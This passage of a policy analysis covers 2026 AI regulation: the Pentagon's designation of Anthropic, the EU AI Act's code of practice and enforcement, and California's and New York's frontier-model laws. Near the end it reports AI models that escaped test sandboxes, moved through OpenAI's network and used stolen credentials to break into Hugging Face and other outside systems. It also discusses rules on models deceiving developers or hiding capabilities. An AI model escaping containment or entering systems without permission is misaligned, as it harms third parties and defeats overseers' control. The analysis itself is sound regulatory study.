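The government is also a large customer, and Anthropic had already learned that rejecting its terms could have serious consequences. Anthropic's contracts for national security work prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused the day before. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives this chronology from the later court opinion.

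On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. President Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using them. The designation also applied to contractors that used Claude in the department's systems, so it went further than a customer's right to stop buying from a supplier whose terms it dislikes.

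Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued an injunction on 26 March that temporarily blocked both the designation under the first statute and the president's directive (Fortune, 2026). Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic* lists three grounds on which she thought Anthropic was likely to win: retaliation for protected speech, denial of due process, and breach of the statutes that govern agencies. Taft's *Federal Court Enjoins Trump Administration's Anthropic Ban for Government Contractors* explains that the injunction did not require the government to buy anything from Anthropic.

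Lin struck down the designation in August, writing that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) adds that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation. This conduct is hard to reconcile with a sincere belief that the company was a danger.

The challenge to the designation under the second statute went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which had refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. On 25 September the court ruled for the government by two votes to one. The law defines a supply-chain risk with words such as "sabotage" and "manipulate", and the judges disagreed about whether these imply bad intent. CCIA, a technology trade association, sets out both readings in a critical analysis, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision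 Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority held that to manipulate a system is merely to control it skilfully, so Anthropic's reasons for restricting Claude did not matter. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She objected that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk if it is willing to enforce contract terms that the department finds unreasonable.

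The two rulings concern different statutes, so the government's defeat in California did not end the exclusion. Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

This dispute was about military use of a model, and nothing in the CAISI agreements depends on it, but it affects how voluntary those agreements are. A company deciding whether to refuse early access has to consider the risk that another part of the government will retaliate, and the courts may take months to respond. Anthropic waited more than three weeks for its first injunction and almost six months for Lin's final ruling, and the other designation remained in force.

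But fear of retaliation cannot explain the agreements themselves, because Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024, under a different administration and long before these events. The companies also had their own reasons to take part. Government testers know things about weapons and foreign hackers that a company does not, and a developer may find it useful to tell customers that officials have examined its model.

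The government was inconsistent about safety. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions on Claude, while the Commerce Department acted because it thought the restrictions on Fable were too easy to bypass. Being more careful would not protect a company from both kinds of trouble, so it would have to guess what the officials in charge wanted. That is a reason for Congress to put the government's powers and their limits into law.

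### The August framework and the case for secrecy

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August 2026. The tests measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), and the announcement came weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies. A White House official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was complete but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

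The benchmarks and thresholds for a covered model are classified. The framework is unclassified, but the White House would not publish it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret. A developer that knows them can train a model to do badly on the test while leaving its other hacking abilities intact, or to refuse those particular requests. Realistic tests may also contain unpatched software flaws or reveal which attacks American spies most fear. Confidentiality also benefits developers, who may be more willing to hand over an unreleased model without its safeguards if they trust that the results will not reach competitors.

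Whether to publish the thresholds is a harder question. Foreign intelligence services would learn from a published threshold roughly what the NSA considers dangerous, and a developer might be tempted to stop just short of it. But if the threshold is secret, outsiders cannot check whether officials treat companies alike. If the NSA classed one company's model as covered and left out a rival's equally capable one, the first company might delay its release while the second went ahead, and the public could not tell whether the reason was technical or political. That is a reasonable worry after the designation of Anthropic.

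None of these arguments justifies withholding the framework itself. The government has not classified it, and an attacker would gain little from knowing who may take part, how long each stage lasts, who sees the results, or what officials may ask a company to do afterwards. Publishing these basic procedures would let smaller developers prepare on the same terms as the three companies that saw the draft. Those companies may well have given useful technical advice, but outsiders cannot compare the draft with the final version to see whether the companies' comments improved the framework or only made it more convenient for them.

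People with security clearances can still hold officials accountable when the evidence is secret. Members of congressional committees could review the thresholds and results in private, and the agencies could publish how many models they had tested, how long the tests took and how often a developer changed a model as a result. The June order requires none of this. It also gives nobody outside the government a right to enforce its terms in court, so a company that thinks officials have exceeded the framework would have to sue under another law.

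## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

American officials who wanted to test or hold back a model in 2026 relied on agreements, requests and export controls, whereas the European Union has a statute for this. Its AI Act places duties on the developers of general-purpose models, who can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet those duties. The code is an example of co-regulation, written by independent experts with a great deal of advice from industry. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the duties with fines.

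### What the Act requires of developers

The duties cover any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, sets out four that apply to all such companies:

- Keep technical documentation on how the company trained and tested the model, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
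- Tell businesses that build products on the model what it can and cannot do.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the content used in training.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's nearest equivalent to frontier models. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities required for this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below the threshold. The duty to notify partly solves the problem of a regulator that cannot tell whom the law covers, because a developer that stays silent is breaking the law, but the Commission still has to detect the violation.

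Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models from attackers. The Act does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. A company relying only on the Act would not know whether three weeks of testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons was enough.

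### How the code fills the gap

The Act requires the AI Office to encourage codes of practice that cover these duties. Developers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the present code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

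Signing the code makes supervision more predictable. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the code. A company that follows the code therefore has a good idea of what officials will ask.

But signing the code does not give a company legal immunity. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must treat it as compliant on the points the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, states explicitly that the code gives no such presumption. In principle, the Commission could decide that a signatory had followed the code and still broken the Act.

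A company that does not sign has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. It might submit its own framework, test results and security policies, and argue that together they meet the Act's requirements. This is probably more work, and the outcome is less certain. In July 2025 the Commission warned that these companies might face more scrutiny. A company that refuses to sign the code has the same legal duties as before and has only turned down one way of proving that it meets them, whereas a company that refused to sign the White House pledge of 2023 had no such duties.

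### The safety and security chapter

The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all developers, and one on safety and security for the few whose models pose systemic risk. The safety chapter contains ten commitments, which follow roughly the same steps as companies' own safety frameworks. A company writes a framework, identifies the risks of a particular model, runs evaluations, decides whether the risks are acceptable, applies safeguards and reports on the results. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

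The code follows the companies' own practice most clearly in how it handles the decision to release a model. A signatory defines tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and says which safeguards each tier requires. It promises to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The companies' frameworks and the Seoul commitments already worked this way. The code also shares the frameworks' main weakness, which is that companies largely define the tiers themselves.

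The code goes further on disclosure. A signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it. It must also record what it changes in the framework and why, which Google DeepMind and xAI failed to do clearly in 2025. For each systemic-risk model, it must give the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on the market, or an interim report by then and the full one within another 15 business days. Such a rule would have made Google's three-week delay over Gemini 2.5 Pro much easier to judge. The public gains less, because a signatory has to publish only summaries, and only where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

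The code's other large addition is outside testing, which company frameworks mostly leave to the developer's discretion. Under the code, both the company's own staff and independent external evaluators must test a systemic-risk model. The company can skip outside testing only if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. Both exceptions are sensible, but a company that wanted to avoid outside testing would try to use one of them.

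The code also sets specific deadlines for the reports that the Act requires "without undue delay". A signatory has two days to send a first report if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

### Who wrote it

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, mostly academics, to chair four working groups and write the code. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures to reduce risk, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on companies' internal governance. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), a repost of the Commission's announcement. They included model developers, smaller businesses,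 academics, AI safety experts, copyright holders and civil society groups.

Work on the code began in the autumn of 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and between drafts they collected written comments and held large online meetings. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025) mentions that the final text was delayed from May. It appeared on 10 July 2025, only three weeks before the duties took effect.

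In each round of drafting, the Commission invited model developers to separate workshops with the chairs, in addition to the meetings open to everyone.

### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The list of risks that every signatory must assess was among the most contested parts of the text, and it changed a good deal between drafts:

| Version | Place of large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|
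| First draft, November 2024 | On the main list of systemic risks, next to cyberattacks and weapons |
| Third draft, March 2025 | On a separate list of additional risks for companies to consider |
| Final code, July 2025 | Not among the four compulsory risks, but companies must consider threats to fundamental rights when looking for others |

The change matters because companies must apply the whole procedure to compulsory risks, including tiers, evaluations and a decision on whether the risk is acceptable, but first decide for themselves whether other risks are systemic. In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the draft narrowed what legislators had agreed. Reporters Without Borders left the process that month because the draft neglected threats to reliable information.

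Both sides could cite the Act. It defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which supports a short list, because even a fairly weak model can discriminate when it screens job applicants. But the same definition names harm to fundamental rights as one of the effects that can make a risk systemic. The code's final wording is a compromise that leans towards the companies' view. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes threats to fundamental rights, as well as the code's four compulsory risks, in its list of large-scale harms that developers must address, so the AI Office may ask about those threats anyway.

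### Privileged access and overreach

In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the developers' workshops amounted to privileged access. Most civil society groups took part through online meetings with hundreds of participants, where they could submit questions and vote on which ones the chairs should answer. A developer in a small workshop could explain at length why a measure was impractical, with nobody from civil society there to disagree.

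The Commission said it held the workshops with developers because the code addressed them, and it promised to share minutes with the other participants. Meeting developers made some sense, since the chairs needed to know, for example, how long a serious evaluation takes. But critics who relied on the minutes could respond only after the workshops were over. The Commission could also have invited a few independent evaluators, who would have known when a developer was exaggerating a technical objection.

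Companies complained that the code was too demanding. The trade association CCIA objected to the third draft's external risk assessments because the Act does not mention them. That is correct, although the Act does require evaluation and does not specify who should carry it out. The official position, which Paul, Weiss quotes, is that the code helps developers meet existing duties "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". This is hard to accept literally, since paying an outside evaluator is a burden, and a better answer to the companies is that signing the code is voluntary.

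In the summer of 2025, nearly 50 large European firms, including Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz, asked for a two-year pause to the Act's whole timetable, and their chief executives complained that complex rules endangered Europe's AI ambitions (Dawn, 2025). The Commission refused. A year later the EU postponed the part of the Act on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but the duties on general-purpose models took effect on time.

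Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the workshops changed the text. Discrimination moved down the list, as many developers wanted. The requirement for outside testing survived, with exceptions, although the industry had attacked it. If developers had controlled the drafting, that requirement would have been an obvious one to remove.

### Who signed and who refused

*Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (Euronews, 2025) reports that the European Commission named 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. The Commission's list has since changed and now includes 21 companies that have signed the whole code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, and the European developers Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. Many of the others are small firms that the safety chapter is unlikely to affect.

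Google signed but said the Act and the code risked slowing AI development in Europe. It also worried about departures from EU copyright law and the exposure of trade secrets. xAI called the copyright part "over-reach" and signed only the safety and security chapter. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the duties on copyright and transparency.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta is the only member of the Frontier Model Forum that has not signed. Its refusal is some evidence that the code requires more than Meta was already doing, though Meta may also have calculated that it could satisfy the Commission more easily in its own way. No large Chinese developer has signed either, though the Act also applies to those that sell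 models in the EU.

The code commits two signatories to things they failed to do or backed away from elsewhere. Mistral did not publish the safety framework it promised in Seoul, but as a signatory it must give the AI Office one for any model with systemic risk. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause, but the code still commits it to go ahead only with models whose risks it finds acceptable. The two positions may be formally compatible because Anthropic sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, though the AI Office can at least ask to see them.

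Signatories have also formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code consistently. A shared interpretation saves everyone work, but the taskforce gives developers another opportunity to shape the rules without other interested groups present. The nearest counterpart is the Act's Advisory Forum, which includes civil society. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the forum met for only the second time in November 2026.

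### The AI Office's powers

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them. It held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers instead, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these as still its "first tool of choice". Where they are not enough, the AI Office has since 2 August 2026 been able to:

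- demand information and documents;
- demand access to a model in order to evaluate it;
- require the developer to reduce a risk;
- require it to restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it;
- impose fines.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million could still face a fine of €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. A large developer could lose much more than the fine by withdrawing from a market of about 450 million people.

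Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. That concession is becoming less important because they replace their leading models every few months.

The amendments of July 2026 left these powers and fines in place. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), mainly postponed the rules on high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. Its one change to codes of practice was to remove the Commission's option to approve a code by a formal legal act and give it general validity throughout the EU. The European Parliament and Council considered this option unnecessary because codes have only "limited legal effect". The present code keeps its role, but the Commission has lost a possible way of giving it more weight with companies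 that have not signed.

The Omnibus extended the AI Office's exclusive authority over products built on a general-purpose model to cases where different firms in the same corporate group make the product and the model. It also required the Commission to give the office enough permanent expert staff for the work.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), three weeks after gaining its powers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The questions also covered how much access they give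 outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it.

The requests came shortly after AI agents had escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked outside organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai). In September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned that the EU could recall models in extreme cases. The Commission had not previously raised a recall over particular incidents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern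 mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By late November it had gone back to both companies to ask how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

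On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. The Commission would say only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not announced a fine or an order to change a model under these rules.

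A case over the escapes would test how far the Act reaches, which Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned in October. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Its definition of such testing seems to assume that the testing is deliberate, and neither company intended its agents to leave the test environment. The Commission's better argument is probably that the Act requires developers to assess systemic risks arising from "the development" of their models as well as from their sale and use. That wording would mean little if it never covered anything before release. A company could reply that the duty begins only once it has placed the model on the market.

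The AI Office is small for the job. It had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports the office, which has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who may know things that a company would leave out of its reports.

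Fines also carry political risks. When the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most of the developers that the safety chapter covers are American. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had joined a public appeal to use the new powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

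In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, such as how much computing power they used and what their tests showed. Tougher penalties would not fix this weakness. The signatories asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims. The AI Office already has the legal power to access a model and run its own tests, which CAISI can do only if a developer agrees, but the office needs staff who know how to use that power.

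## California and New York laws that build on company frameworks

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so its binding rules written for frontier models come from the states. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. Both laws, which replaced stricter bills, require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, much as companies promised to do in Seoul. SB 53 also lets the state penalize a company for breaking its own framework.

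### From a veto to a narrower law

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole system down before training a model. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and an outside auditor would have checked its compliance. If a model caused serious harm, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

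Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based more firmly on evidence, but agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe to act. He then asked a group led by three academics and policy experts for a report, which appeared in June 2025 and discussed transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation.

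Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out some of its recommendations. The committee called the new bill "very light-touch", and lawmakers had already narrowed it further to satisfy opponents. Among other changes, they:

- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue at which the main duties apply from $100 million to $500 million;
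- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
- made companies' risk assessments of internally used models confidential.

Anthropic supported the bill, while OpenAI lobbied against it. Newsom signed it in September 2025, although it does little to address his main objection to SB 1047. It still applies only to very large models, and most of its requirements apply only to companies with high revenue. The biggest difference is that it requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have.

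### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, which defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A "large" frontier developer is one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. A frontier developer with less revenue, such as a start-up with few customers, must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but it does not need a framework.

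A large developer's framework must explain how the company approaches ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. It covers catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons, carrying out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful supervision, or escaping control. Critics cited by CalMatters (2025) object that the definition leaves out disinformation and discrimination.

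By the time it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The White House pledge had no such deadline when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "preview". Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it lets a third party use it, whatever the release is called, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

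Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury.
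2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Cal OES keeps these reports confidential, though from 2027 it must give the legislature an anonymised summary each year. Large developers also send Cal OES summaries of the risks from their internal models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

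The whistleblower rules cover employees whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a serious danger or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The rules do not cover contractors or disclosures to the press, but they are valuable because an employee may be the only person able to tell the state that a company is ignoring its framework.

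### Enforcing a company's own promises

California's attorney general can sue a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". This is the main advance over the Seoul commitments, which carried no penalty. But the state does not decide how much risk is acceptable, and it cannot reject a weak framework.

A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. A three-week test violates a framework that promises four weeks of outside testing for every new model, but almost anything complies with a promise to consult outsiders where appropriate. Google DeepMind and xAI loosened the wording of their frameworks in 2025, before any American law could hold them to those frameworks, and SB 53 gives companies another reason to do the same. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* criticizes companies for both assessing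 themselves and writing the standards for the assessment.

The law provides some protection against this. A company must address all ten subjects, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. But the justification doesn't need any official's approval, and the company can apparently make the change before disclosing it to the public.

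SB 53's section on framework changes does little to stop a company from withdrawing a commitment. In February 2026, almost two months after the law took effect, Anthropic rewrote its policy and withdrew its general promise to pause. It published the new policy with a long explanation, and the section requires nothing more.

The penalty is also small, with a maximum of $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, it is 0.005%, whereas the EU could fine the same company up to €600 million. Penalties for several violations could add up, but the statute does not specify how to count them, for example whether each day of non-compliance is a new violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so SB 53 sets no fine for a smaller developer that hides an incident.

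A company might still care more about a court ruling that it broke its own safety rules than about the fine. Customers and investors would notice the ruling, and it would be harder to dismiss than a watchdog's complaint.

### How New York's bill changed after it passed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers amend it, then signed the heavily amended version on 27 March 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which opposed the stronger rules the sponsors wanted.

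| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test of a developer's size | Over $100 million in computing costs to train a model | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
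| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office |

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protection that appeared in earlier drafts.

New York thus dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases, the part of the bill that most resembled SB 1047. Developers may also have welcomed the alignment between the two states' laws for a less self-interested reason, because one framework can now largely serve both states.

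New York's law is still stricter than California's in some respects. Its maximum penalty for repeat violations is three times as high, and developers have three days to report most incidents instead of 15. The new office, within the state's Department of Financial Services, can also make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Officials in California can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. New York's office could use its rulemaking power to respond to vague frameworks without waiting for another bill, although companies would dispute how far that power extends.

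### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first released model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its framework. OpenAI wrote in the safety report that it had no definitive evidence the model reached that level and had classified it this way as a precaution.

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had noticed Anthropic removing the White House commitments, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore the law. The framework requires safeguards to stop models with High cyber capability from deceiving the company, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The group said OpenAI released the model without these safeguards.

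OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it requires the extra safeguards only when a model also has long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). OpenAI's tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy, but the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

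OpenAI may have intended this interpretation from the start, but it put the clarification in the safety report for the model in dispute. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, did not find the original wording ambiguous. If a company can decide what its framework means on the day it releases a model, the framework does not restrict the company much.

Under the statute, a company such as OpenAI has a defence for a false statement about its compliance if it acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable. There is no such defence for failing to follow the framework itself, so a court would have to decide what the framework's wording required.

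No court has done so. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No official finding on the allegation had become public by early December 2026. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires little more than an honest plan of the company's choice.

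In September the group made a second allegation, about OpenAI's Astra models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the group's claim that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and had not done so. This allegation should be easier to settle than the first, because anyone can check whether a document is public. It would be harder to establish when the promise required OpenAI to publish it.

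### How models escaped their tests in 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 tested the reporting rules. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from attacking computers and placed the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route out was an internal service that fetched software packages.

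KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports the company's account of what happened next. The models found an unknown flaw in the service and used it to move through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to their test, and broke into it with the help of stolen credentials. Mission Local reports that about 700 AI agents joined the attack.

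Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI realised its own test had caused it. OpenAI then published its account. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents soon afterwards.

By 9 September Anthropic had described four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that month that the models had behaved recklessly and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Google also confirmed that one of its models had entered outside companies' systems.

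### Required and voluntary disclosures

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. There were no publicly known deaths or injuries, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

That left the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer. The law excludes tests designed to make a model do this. KQED wrote that the exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, so California could have argued that the exclusion did not apply. The state would still have had to show that the models used deception, and exploiting a software flaw is not clearly deceptive.

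Under Cal OES's interpretation, SB 53 did not require OpenAI's public account. Even if the law had required a report, OpenAI could have sent it to the state confidentially. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but that does not show whether any law required it to.

Even less is known about the other companies. Incident reports are confidential, so the public record does not show whether Anthropic, Meta or Google sent one to California. It also does not show whether any company had warned Cal OES, in its regular summaries of internal risks, that models might escape from tests. Those summaries are the main way the state could have learned of the risk in advance under SB 53, so legislators have good reason to ask what they contained.

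Wiener defended the law in July as strong but unfinished. By September, he thought Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That bill would at least have required cybersecurity safeguards before training, but it might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI had a sandbox and did not know about its flaw.

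OpenAI also changed its position, asking California in August to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen security throughout development. A software executive interviewed in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) warned that the cost could create a "moat" against smaller competitors, but thought the rules might still be necessary. The moat argument is weak as long as the new duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue, but it would become much stronger if the legislature extended them to start-ups.

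### California's lawsuit under older laws

In August, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued the company in mid-November.

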